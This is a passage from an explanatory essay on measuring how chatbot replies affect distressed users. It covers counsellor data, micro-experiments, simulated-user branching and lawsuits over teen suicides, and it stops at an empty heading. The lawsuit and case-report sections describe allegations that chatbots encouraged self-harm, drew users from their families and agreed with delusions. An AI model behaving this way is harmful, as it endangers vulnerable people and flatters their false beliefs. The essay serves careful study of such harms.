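To address the second bias, they measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. Suppose two counsellors are equally good, but by luck one gets 30 cheerful texters in 80 conversations and the other gets 20. Cheerful texters draw cheerful answers and give good ratings, so the first counsellor will seem both more positive and more effective. Luck in the even-numbered conversations doesn't predict luck in the odd-numbered ones, so comparing habits in one half with outcomes in the other removes this false link. If the first counsellor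 always works when texters are more cheerful, both halves will contain more of them, so the comparison within shifts is also needed.

Some of the links almost disappeared under stricter comparisons. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages, and those that did not averaged 20.0. In the simple comparison, counsellors who had longer conversations also closed far more of them properly. But an abandoned conversation is short by definition. The link between length and closure fell drastically once the researchers measured counsellors' habits and outcomes in separate conversations, and it was no longer statistically significant after they also compared counsellors within shifts.

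The apparent benefit of positive language was also largely due to circumstances, perhaps because texters who were easier to help drew more positive messages. Writing longer messages and using words similar to the texter's own still looked promising for ratings after both corrections.

Even the links that remained were weak. The researchers trained a program on counsellors' habits in their first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors who worked the same shift would do better in the next 40. It was right 56.6% of the time for ratings and 50.8% for proper closes, compared with 50% by chance.

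Predictions from counsellors' past ratings were right only 53.1% of the time, so habits predicted future ratings better than past ratings did. One likely reason is that 40 conversations produce only about 12 ratings, nearly all positive.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the quarter of counsellors predicted to do best had taken every conversation in a shift. Ratings would have been better in 74% of the 55 shifts they examined, but proper closes would not have increased significantly. This calculation from old records does not account for, for instance, how tired those counsellors would have become.

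The study shows how much of a plausible correlation can disappear when researchers deal with just two sources of bias. But it measures the effect of assigning a certain kind of counsellor, not the effect of a message. Counsellors who write long messages may also read more carefully, so sending them more texters could help even if telling other counsellors to write longer messages did nothing.

A version of the model is the chatbot equivalent of a counsellor. A developer that randomly assigned users among several versions within each hour could compare the versions in the same way. This would measure a policy effect, as a trial of a whole chatbot does.

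### Experiments with one participant

The records of a crisis service don't show what else a counsellor might have written, or how likely it was, but a researcher can find this out for a chatbot. A language model writes a reply about a word at a time. At each step it calculates the probabilities of many possible continuations, and the system usually uses these to draw one at random, so the reply the woman received depended partly on chance. If a developer ran the model 100 times on everything she had written by two in the morning, 70 of the replies might offer the helpline number and the other 30 might ask about tomorrow.

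Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, call this a *micro experiment*, an experiment with a single participant. Nobody else has the same history or the same set of possible replies, but a developer can average over a great many such experiments. This requires two things beyond the usual record of what the user received and how they fared:

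1. At least one reply that the chatbot could have sent but didn't.
2. The probability of that reply relative to the one it sent, or some way to estimate this, such as running the model again on the same input.

The researcher then sorts the replies by a feature, such as whether they are reassuring. Let q be the probability that the chatbot would send a particular user a reassuring reply, and let Y be that user's outcome. Each user contributes

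Y / q if the reply was reassuring

−Y / (1 − q) if it was not

and the average of these contributions over all users is the estimated effect of reassurance. This is the same weighting as in micro-randomised trials, except that here the probabilities come from the chatbot itself.

The example of the therapists who mostly reassured their severely distressed clients shows how this works. This time, a chatbot has 100 severely distressed users and 100 mildly distressed ones. It sends a reassuring reply to each severely distressed user with probability 0.8 and to each mildly distressed user with probability 0.2. As before, without reassurance, severely distressed users end up at 8 on a ten-point distress scale and mildly distressed users at 3. Reassurance lowers distress by 1 point in both groups.

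| Users | Reply | Number | Distress | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Reassuring | 80 | 7 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Severe | Other | 20 | 8 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Mild | Reassuring | 20 | 2 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Mild | Other | 80 | 3 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

Without the weights, reassured users average 6.0 and the others 4.0, so reassurance appears to raise distress by 2 points. With the weights, each kind of reply has 100 severe and 100 mild users. Reassured users then average (7 + 2) / 2, or 4.5, and the others average (8 + 3) / 2, or 5.5. The difference is −1, which is the true effect.

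The researcher did not need to know who was severely distressed. Adjusting for severity, as psychotherapy researchers do, fails if the questionnaire puts people in the wrong group. Here, anything about a user that influenced the reply did so by changing the model's probability of giving it, and the researcher can find that probability by running the model again.

### Finding the probabilities

Some companies let developers see the probability that a model assigned to each piece of a reply. Multiplying these gives the probability of that exact text, which is tiny. To estimate the probability of a reassuring reply in any wording, a researcher can run the model repeatedly on the same input and count how many of the replies are reassuring.

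Dividing by an estimated probability introduces a small bias, because underestimating the probability raises the weight more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Athey and colleagues avoid this bias by running the model until it has produced a set number of replies of the kind the user received, however many runs that takes. For example, if the user received a reassuring reply and the model takes 25 runs to produce five reassuring replies, the weight is 25 / 5, or 5. On average, this method gives exactly the right weight.

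An even simpler method is to run the model once more for each user and keep only the users for whom one reply, sent or unsent, is reassuring and the other is not. Of the 80 severe users who received reassurance, a fifth, or 16, would have a non-reassuring alternative. Of the 20 who did not receive it, four fifths, also 16, would have a reassuring one. The mild users split in the same way, 16 and 16. This leaves 64 users and drops the other 136. Among the 64, the reassured users average 4.5 and the others 5.5, so the difference is again −1, this time without weights.

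Researchers should not combine the two methods. Athey and colleagues suggest doing so, by making a second call to the model and then weighting by the relative probabilities of the two replies. This appears to be a mistake if the second reply is another independent draw from the same model. Either reply could equally well have come first, so the pairs are already balanced, and weighting them corrects for the same thing twice. In the example, weighting the 64 users by 0.8 and 0.2 would give an effect of −6.25 instead of −1. Weighting is right if a system first settles on two candidates and then chooses between them with unequal probabilities, as a recommendation system might.

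The unsent replies also provide a check, because a reply that nobody saw can't affect anyone. If it predicts the outcome, something else must be responsible. In the example, reassured users average 6.7 points of distress if their unsent reply was also reassuring and 4.5 if it wasn't. This difference shows that the chatbot tends to reassure people who are more distressed.

### What the estimate means

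The result is an average over many users and many pairs of replies. It shows what would happen if the chatbot always sent the more reassuring of two replies it might have written anyway. This helps a developer decide whether to make the chatbot more reassuring.

The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of reassurance, because the chatbot's randomness doesn't solve the bundling problem that Fresh and Shin describe. If the reassuring replies are also shorter and ask fewer questions, the estimate includes the effects of those differences. A researcher can limit the comparison to pairs of replies that differ in reassurance but have the same length and number of questions. If the chatbot never writes such pairs, the researcher can't use its records to separate the effects of these features.

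Athey and colleagues don't apply their method to real conversations. Their main example is a hypothetical language model that writes loan appeals on a lending platform. They also work through a mathematical model in which a recommendation system shows concrete appeals to people who like concreteness and also happen to approve more loans. A simple comparison then overestimates the effect of concreteness. Adjusting for people's recorded preferences corrects this, unless the system also responds to a trait that the researcher has no data on. The comparison within pairs gives the right answer in both cases.

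This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Whether they hold for a commercial chatbot depends on how its developer built it.

### Memory, routing and second attempts

Many chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and use them when they reply. To find the right probabilities, the researcher has to run the model on everything it was given at the time, including these memories and the developer's hidden instructions. Suppose the severe and mild users in the example had typed much the same things that night, and the chatbot reassured the severe ones more often only because of what they had told it last month. If the researcher left out the memories, the model might produce reassuring replies half the time for everybody. All the weights would then be equal, and the estimate would again be +2, which is wrong.

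Athey and colleagues propose a test for such errors. Among users for whom the reruns produce a reassuring reply 50% of the time, about 50% should have received one. The test would miss the error in this case, because 100 of the 200 users received a reassuring reply. It is therefore safer to generate the unsent reply at the same time as the real one, from the same input.

Similar problems arise if a service sends each message to whichever of its models seems most suitable. Severe users might get a model that reassures 80% of the time, and mild users one that does so 20% of the time. To get the correct probabilities, each message has to be rerun on the model that answered it, rather than all of them on one model. If the service never sends severe users to the other model, the records still can't show whether they would do better with it. The developer also has to keep old models available.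 Athey and colleagues note that companies have kept most, but not all, of them accessible.

Some systems write several replies and send the one that a scoring model rates highest. If the system always sends the top-scoring reply, it would never have sent the others from that batch, so they don't show what else the user might have received. To learn that, the researcher would have to repeat the whole process, including the scoring.

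Users can also interfere with the randomness by asking for another reply. In this example, reassurance has no effect, and the chatbot reassures each user with probability 0.5. The 50 severe users who don't get a reassuring reply all ask for a new one, and 25 of them then get reassurance. Mild users never ask. A researcher who looks only at the last reply each person received would find 75 severe and 50 mild users with reassurance, and 25 severe and 50 mild users without it. Distress is still 8 for severe users and 3 for mild users, so the average would be 6.0 with reassurance and 4.7 without it, and reassurance would appear to raise distress by 1.3 points.

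The solution is to group people by the *first* reply they received, whatever they did next. Comparing the groups then measures the effect of receiving that reply first, including any effect of asking for another.

### Replies that almost never occur

The method works only if the chatbot could have given a reply different enough to matter. Much of the randomness in its replies may only affect wording, such as whether it writes "that sounds hard" or "that sounds difficult". Developers also train chatbots to respond consistently when a user seems to be in danger, so the records may contain the least information about these cases, where the choice of reply matters most.

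When one kind of reply is rare, the few users who receive it get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. If outcomes vary equally after both kinds of reply, the number of users needed is proportional to 1 / (q × (1 − q)), where q is the probability of one kind. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD takes about 314,000 users in total when both kinds are equally likely, and about 8 million when one has a probability of only 1%.

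Athey and colleagues recommend leaving out users for whom either kind of reply was very unlikely. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then applies only to the users who remain. If the chatbot almost always gives the helpline number to people who mention suicide, an estimate of the number's effect will exclude those people.

A developer could learn more by varying the chatbot's replies more. But it would then be changing what the chatbot tells people in distress for the sake of research, and the method would lose its main ethical advantage over an experiment.

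### Users who leave and outcomes nobody records

A chatbot samples a new reply at every turn, so a conversation with 40 turns contains 40 small experiments. The later ones include only users who are still in the conversation, as in any experiment that randomises late replies. Using the next message as the outcome creates a more serious problem. Suppose reassurance calms a fifth of users so well that they close the app. The next messages then come only from users it did not calm, so the reassurance looks less helpful than it was.

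Measuring mood at a fixed time, such as the following evening, avoids this problem, but ordinary records don't contain that information. They show what the woman typed and when she stopped typing, but not whether she slept, called her sister or felt better the next day. The chatbot's randomness makes it easy to compare replies fairly, but the comparison also needs a recorded outcome, which these records lack.

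The developer would therefore have to ask people how they are. If 29% answered, as at the crisis service, getting 314,000 answers would mean asking roughly 1.1 million people. The weights correct for differences in who received which reply, but not in who answers the question.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how often a counsellor's texters gave ratings and how positive those ratings were. This is some reassurance that missing ratings don't distort comparisons between counsellors. But it doesn't show that the 71% of conversations without a rating went as well as the rest, and a developer comparing two kinds of reply would still have to check whether one of them makes people less likely to give a rating.

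## Simulated users

A chatbot's records show what the woman wrote after reply B, but not what she would have written after reply A. A researcher can simulate both. A language model plays the woman and talks to the chatbot until just before the reply. The researcher then copies the conversation and continues one copy with A and the other with B. In this *branching* design, the two conversations have word-for-word identical histories, which practically never happens with two real users. The researcher can also repeat the comparison thousands of times without risk to anyone in distress.

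The missing counterfactual then exists, but only for the program that plays the woman. How well it applies to real women depends on how closely the program's reactions resemble theirs.

### Rewriting one message

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used branching in SIM-VAIL, a system for testing how chatbots treat vulnerable users. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. A language model played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was at every turn, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (clearly harmful).

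The simulated users had instructions to draw out harmful replies, so the results show how chatbots respond to that pressure, not how often real people receive such replies. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on and was worst with simulated psychosis and mania.

For the branching experiments, the researchers went back to the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more. They branched 518 conversations, although the caption to the results gives 482.

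In the first experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply to put less pressure on the chatbot, then had the chatbot answer both versions. The original message needed a new answer because the concerning reply was chosen for its high score, which was partly due to chance, so a second attempt would tend to score lower anyway. The answers to the rewritten messages were much less concerning (t = −38.29).

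The second experiment replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let both branches continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer reply (t = −9.33). Over the five replies after the change, the estimated difference was 0.41 points on the ten-point scale, with no statistically significant fading. Some fading is still possible, since the estimated trend would reduce the difference by about 0.12 points from the first of these replies to the fifth.

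A t statistic grows with the number of conversations, so it does not measure the size of an effect. Dividing it by the square root of that number gives about 1.7 standard deviations for the rewritten user message and 0.4 for the rewritten reply, whichever count is right. These are standard deviations of the differences between paired branches, so they cannot be compared with the effects on people's mood given earlier.

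Both experiments measured the chatbot's behaviour, as scored by another program, rather than anyone's wellbeing. A safer reply made the chatbot's later replies safer. This may well be good for users, but the users in the experiment were simulated and could not feel better or worse.

The first experiment is the more convincing of the two because a real chatbot responds to the rewritten message. Researchers can study how a chatbot reacts to a user's words without simulating the user. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrote single messages from real participants and kept the rest of the conversation fixed, because fully simulated conversations had differed from human ones. When the researchers turned remarks about a possible answer into requests for the solution, the assistant started giving the correct answer in 155 of 343 cases and stopped giving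 it in 10.

SIM-VAIL's second experiment relies on the simulated user for every message after the change. An experiment on how a reply affects the *user* would also rely on the simulation for its outcome.

### How far clinicians agree about one reply

To check the automated judge, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The correlation between the doctors' ratings and the judge's was 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.41. The researchers conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That seems fair, but it is a low standard.

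The judge may be better than its correlation of 0.49 makes it look. If two doctors correlate 0.41 and their errors are independent, each correlates about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with the view they share. Dividing 0.49 by 0.64 gives the judge a correlation of about 0.77 with that shared view, higher than a single doctor's 0.64.

The low agreement makes it hard to label single turns reliably. Agreement was 0.31 on a stricter measure that also counts one doctor being generally harsher than another as disagreement, so less than a third of the variation in ratings reflects differences between replies that doctors agree on. By the standard formula for averaging raters, about nine doctors would have to rate each reply to give a label with a reliability of 0.8. The branching experiments could still detect differences with such a noisy score because averages over hundreds of replies can be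 precise.

Agreement would probably be lower still in ordinary use. The researchers chose exchanges spread evenly over the judge's ten score levels, so many were clearly good or clearly bad. Most everyday replies would probably score close together at the safe end, making them harder to tell apart.

Whole conversations may be easier to rate. The judge's scores for these agreed well with a psychiatrist's (0.73), but the psychiatrist was Weilnhammer, who helped design the evaluation. Weilnhammer is also a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, and another of the researchers works there. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, but its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

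The doctors also rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But a message can sound genuine without portraying the intended person. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time. Their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time, little better than guessing among three levels, though most were wrong by just one level.

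### When the reply changes who the user is

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that the two branches of a simulation may not contain the same person.

A description of a simulated user leaves out nearly everything about them, and the language model fills the gaps from the rest of the conversation. Lin and colleagues use the term *user drift* for the way the simulated user changes as a result. They imagine a 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. One coach asks technical questions about his training, and the model starts to write him as a serious athlete. The other talks about exercise in general terms, and the model writes him as someone less active. If he is more satisfied with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have made him easier to please.

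In a simulation, unlike in a real experiment, the reply can change who the woman was before she received it. This is because the model has learned from ordinary text, in which people's circumstances affect what others say to them. Helpline numbers go mostly to people in serious trouble, so a model given reply B may write the woman's next message as if she had been in serious trouble all along.

Suppose the description fits two kinds of women equally well. Those in crisis would rate their mood 3 the next evening and the others would rate it 6, whichever reply they received, so the true effect of B is zero. But if the model plays a woman in crisis 40% of the time after A and 70% of the time after B, the simulated averages are 4.8 and 3.9, and B appears to lower mood by 0.9 points. Ordinary chat logs have the same confounding, but here it comes from the model's training data.

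Using the same long history in every simulation reduces the problem because it specifies more facts about the woman, but it can't include everything that affects how she will feel, such as whether she has attempted suicide before and never mentioned it.

Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking simulated users about things the experiment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call such measures *negative control outcomes*. In one experiment, simulated users read one of two leading statements before answering a political survey question. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with a chatbot that praised or criticized it. The researchers asked each negative control question in a separate copy of the conversation, so it could not influence the main answer.

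The researchers measured drift as the share of answers that would have to change for the two groups to match. For example, if there were two parties, and 40% of simulated users belonged to the first party after one statement and 60% after the other, the drift would be 0.2. Most models showed substantial drift, although two of the smaller ones showed very little in the film experiment. Some of the measured drift is due to chance, because two finite samples rarely match exactly.

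To correct this, the researchers add details to the description until the groups match. General facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while details closely related to the experiment usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed with the first added details and then stabilized, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. But the method did not work for every model, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.

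A developer could run a similar check on replies A and B. After each reply, it could ask a separate copy of the simulated woman how old she is, whether she lives alone and whether she has attempted suicide before. If the answers differ between branches, the branches are simulating different women. Matching answers would be reassuring only about the traits these questions cover.

### When a simulated outcome can stand in for a real one

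Making simulated users more lifelike does not necessarily make the estimated effects more accurate. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the correlation between the error in predicting answers and the error in estimating effects was only 0.10.

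Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models also linked attitudes to actions too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in one model's simulations. A simulated user who says she intends to call a helpline might likewise be more likely to call than a real user who says the same. These models were small and older, and the topic was climate, so the errors might be smaller or larger with current models and emotional support.

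Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out when simulated outcomes can nevertheless reveal an effect on people. They treat a simulated outcome as a *surrogate*, a substitute measurement like the blood pressure reading that a drug trial may use in place of counting strokes. Their method first uses data from real people to learn how simulated outcomes relate to real ones, and then converts new simulated outcomes accordingly. It requires two conditions:

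- *Surrogacy*: Y ⊥ W | X, Y\*. Here W is the reply, X the person's known traits, Y\* the simulated outcome and Y the real one. Among people with the same traits and the same simulated outcome, the reply tells a researcher nothing more about the real outcome.
- *Comparability*: the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the data from real people.

The conversion can correct systematic errors in the simulation, such as simulated users always rating their mood two points too high. But surrogacy fails if the simulated ratings miss part of the reply's effect. Suppose real women feel better after reply B because a helpline volunteer talks to them for half an hour, and the simulated ratings don't reflect this. Among women with the same simulated rating, those who received B would then feel better than those who received A.

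Persson and colleagues tried the method on real experiments by the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines phrased as questions reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. A language model's unconverted predictions implied a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The best conversion raised this to 0.079 points, which is still only about two thirds of the real effect, although Persson and colleagues say it closes the gap. Chance could explain the remaining difference.

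Researchers can test surrogacy on replies they have already tried on people by checking whether the converted predictions are right on average for each reply. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that the conversion will work for a new reply. Later outcomes add another step, because the simulated mood has to predict real mood the next day, which has to predict wellbeing a month later.

A developer would therefore need data on real users' outcomes after different replies before relying on simulated ones. Persson and colleagues recommend weighing the cost of a human pilot study against the consequences of choosing the wrong treatment. A pilot for a single reply would have to be large, because an error of 0.01 SD in the conversion would be ten times the 0.001 SD effect considered earlier.

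### Comparing simulated reactions with real ones

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared how real and simulated users reacted to the same chatbot messages. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had language models write the user's next message. The table shows how often the next message disputed what the chatbot had said or insisted on the user's own view.

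| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

Luna objected mostly when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with the user Luna was playing. Opus objected far too often but did react to being challenged. A simulator that objects too often to both replies distorts a comparison between them less than one that reacts to the wrong thing. The Opus figures come from only about 200 conversations, and the chatbots' challenges were not randomised.

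*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people talk to four chatbots and had GPT-4o, an older model, simulate each person in the same experiment. The simulations reproduced people's average preferences among the chatbots almost perfectly (r = 0.98 to 0.99). But they picked an individual's favourite only 32 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

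When a chatbot tried to build a relationship, real people became slightly more likely to do the same in their next message, but simulated users did not. Real users' conversations about emotional wellbeing also varied more from person to person than their conversations on any other subject, while simulated users' conversations about it were all much alike.

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), which tested simulated patients with depression, offers the closest comparison of emotional change. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages stayed stuck on the problem, with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn, and their messages were turning positive by the fourth. The human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, so real patients might differ from both.

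Other studies also find that simulated people are unusually easy to talk to. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner than human role-players did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users' messages. All these studies compare what people wrote or preferred, which may differ from how they felt.

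A simulated patient who cheers up within four turns whatever the chatbot writes would make almost any chatbot look helpful. Such a patient could also hide the difference between replies A and B, because the patient would soon be cheerful after either one. This problem matters more because some researchers already use simulated users' emotions as training rewards, as *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

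A safer use of simulations is to decide what to test on people. A developer with fifty candidate replies could use simulated conversations to discard those that lead the chatbot into dangerous behaviour, then have clinicians review the rest before randomly assigning any of them to volunteers.

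## Individual cases and the courts

Lawsuits and clinical case reports describe people who came to serious harm, and they often include a record of what a chatbot told them. They also contain the strongest claims about particular replies.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot went from helping with his homework to being his closest confidant, drew him away from his family, and encouraged and helped him to end his life. They quote many of its replies, but they mainly blame the policy, in the sense used earlier. Their legal claims are mostly about the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, and the lack of warnings. For example, they object that it stored personal details, agreed with users too readily and never ended a conversation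 about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Its lawyers also counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or people he trusted (Claims Journal, 2025). They argued that his own misuse or "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot caused or contributed to the harm (TechSpot).

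The case now belongs to a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which began with the dozen lawsuits listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 it included 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the strict rules of product liability would not apply to a service. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

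### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent about ten months using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app and that its human-like design led him to read too much into what the characters wrote.

At first, the companies' main arguments were that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not a product, neither of which concerned causation. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

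No such finding followed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

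### What a transcript can establish

A complete transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, when, and what the user had said before. That is enough to settle some disputes, such as whether the chatbot ever suggested a helpline. Excerpts are less reliable, because each side picks the ones that help its case. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

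Even the full transcript can't show what Adam Raine would have done if the replies had been different. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have come to harm without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him more vulnerable to what it wrote. A hundred suggestions to seek help don't cancel the effect of ChatGPT's other replies. His parents report that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Those flags are evidence of what the company could have known, but they don't show what would have happened if it had acted.

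A transcript can sometimes show that an idea passed from a reply to the user. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" in three sessions with ChatGPT, and Mathias had written a sentence about the "flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. If the transcript shows that ChatGPT used the word "flourishing" first, that would be decent evidence that the chatbot influenced how he expressed himself, though he had also been reading about Stoic philosophy. It would be much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused his death.

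People who know someone well can also misjudge the cause. Sewell Setzer's therapist thought that social media was behind his problems, but did not know that he was using Character.AI. Learning about the app later adds information but does not show that the app was the cause. His parents had also taken away his phone five days before he died, and he had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. His last exchange with the chatbot came moments before his death, so it is plausible that the chatbot influenced him, but he may have made the decision before he wrote.

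Some people would die by suicide soon after talking to a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI reports in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If they die by suicide at roughly the world average rate, about nine per 100,000 people a year, that is more than 1,500 deaths a week. Some of these people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before. The number of lawsuits also does not show how many people chatbots have harmed or helped, because most families never see the chats, and a person whose life was saved by a reply has no reason to sue.

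### A clinical case report

Doctors who publish a case usually have the patient's medical history as well as the chats. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never been psychotic before. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

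When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they may stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away. If it returns when the patient takes the drug again, the suspicion becomes much stronger. The woman's history loosely resembles such a test. Her delusions disappeared after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication, and returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulants and continued her intensive use of chatbots. But so many things changed at once that no one can tell from this sequence whether the chatbot was the cause.

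Pierre and colleagues conclude that new delusions can emerge during immersive chatbot use. They call this "AI-associated" psychosis, which rightly leaves the cause open. They regard the chatbot's tendency to agree as a warning sign, alongside the patient's other risk factors.

The cause of harm is even harder to establish when the user was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT and alleges that it drove him deeper into them. Bipolar episodes can worsen without any chatbot, so even a clear transcript would leave the cause uncertain.

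### What the law asks

Under the basic legal test, *but-for causation*, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This depends on the counterfactual for one person, which nobody can observe. Courts have to decide anyway, and in a civil case the plaintiff only needs to show that causation is more likely than not.

The but-for test gives odd answers when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither counts as a cause, because the house would have burned without it. California courts therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to a 1991 decision, *Mitchell v. Gonzales*. A substantial factor doesn't have to be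 the only cause or the main one. But except in cases like the two fires, conduct doesn't count if the harm would have happened without it.

Dividing an effect among replies is less of a problem in court, because one company's chatbot wrote them all and a court can treat them as a single cause. The Raines do not have to identify which reply made the difference.

The plaintiff must also show that the harm was *foreseeable*, meaning roughly that a reasonable company would have anticipated harm of that kind. This requirement limits the company's responsibility but doesn't measure the reply's effect, since a reply could cause harm that nobody could have predicted or fail to cause harm that the company foresaw.

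Some kinds of harm can be more foreseeable than others. Fortune (2025) describes a lawsuit in which the estate of an 83-year-old woman alleges that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. OpenAI wanted a related federal case to wait for the state proceedings. The Daily Journal reports that the judge refused, partly because the risks a company knows about may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

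The legal standard of proof also differs from statistical significance. A large experiment could show beyond reasonable doubt that a reply raises the risk of harm by 10%, but the reply would still be unlikely to have caused the harm in any particular case.

### The probability of causation

Suppose that a certain kind of reply raises the risk of serious harm from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. A user who received it came to harm. The *probability of causation* is the chance that this user would have been fine without the reply. Under two assumptions, it is

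(R1 − R0) / R1

where R1 is the risk with the reply and R0 the risk without it. The first assumption is that there is no confounding, so that people who received the reply would otherwise have had the same risk as those who did not. The second is that the reply never protects anyone from the harm.

Here the formula gives (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. Two of every three recipients who came to harm would have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which two. One third falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so each of the three would lose in court on these figures alone.

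The reply must more than double the risk of harm for the probability that it caused a given person's harm to exceed one half. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law required this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and a morning-sickness drug. The rule can produce strange results. If a million people receive the reply and 300 come to harm, 100 of them because of the reply, no one is compensated. If the risk with the reply were 5 in 10,000 instead, 500 would come to harm, 300 of them because of the reply, and all 500 could win.

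Details of the case can change the probability. A probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2. If the transcript contains something four times as likely when the reply was responsible as when it was not, the odds become 4 to 2 and the probability rises to two thirds, which could decide the case. But nobody has measured how much more likely any such detail is, so a jury has to guess.

### When the assumptions fail

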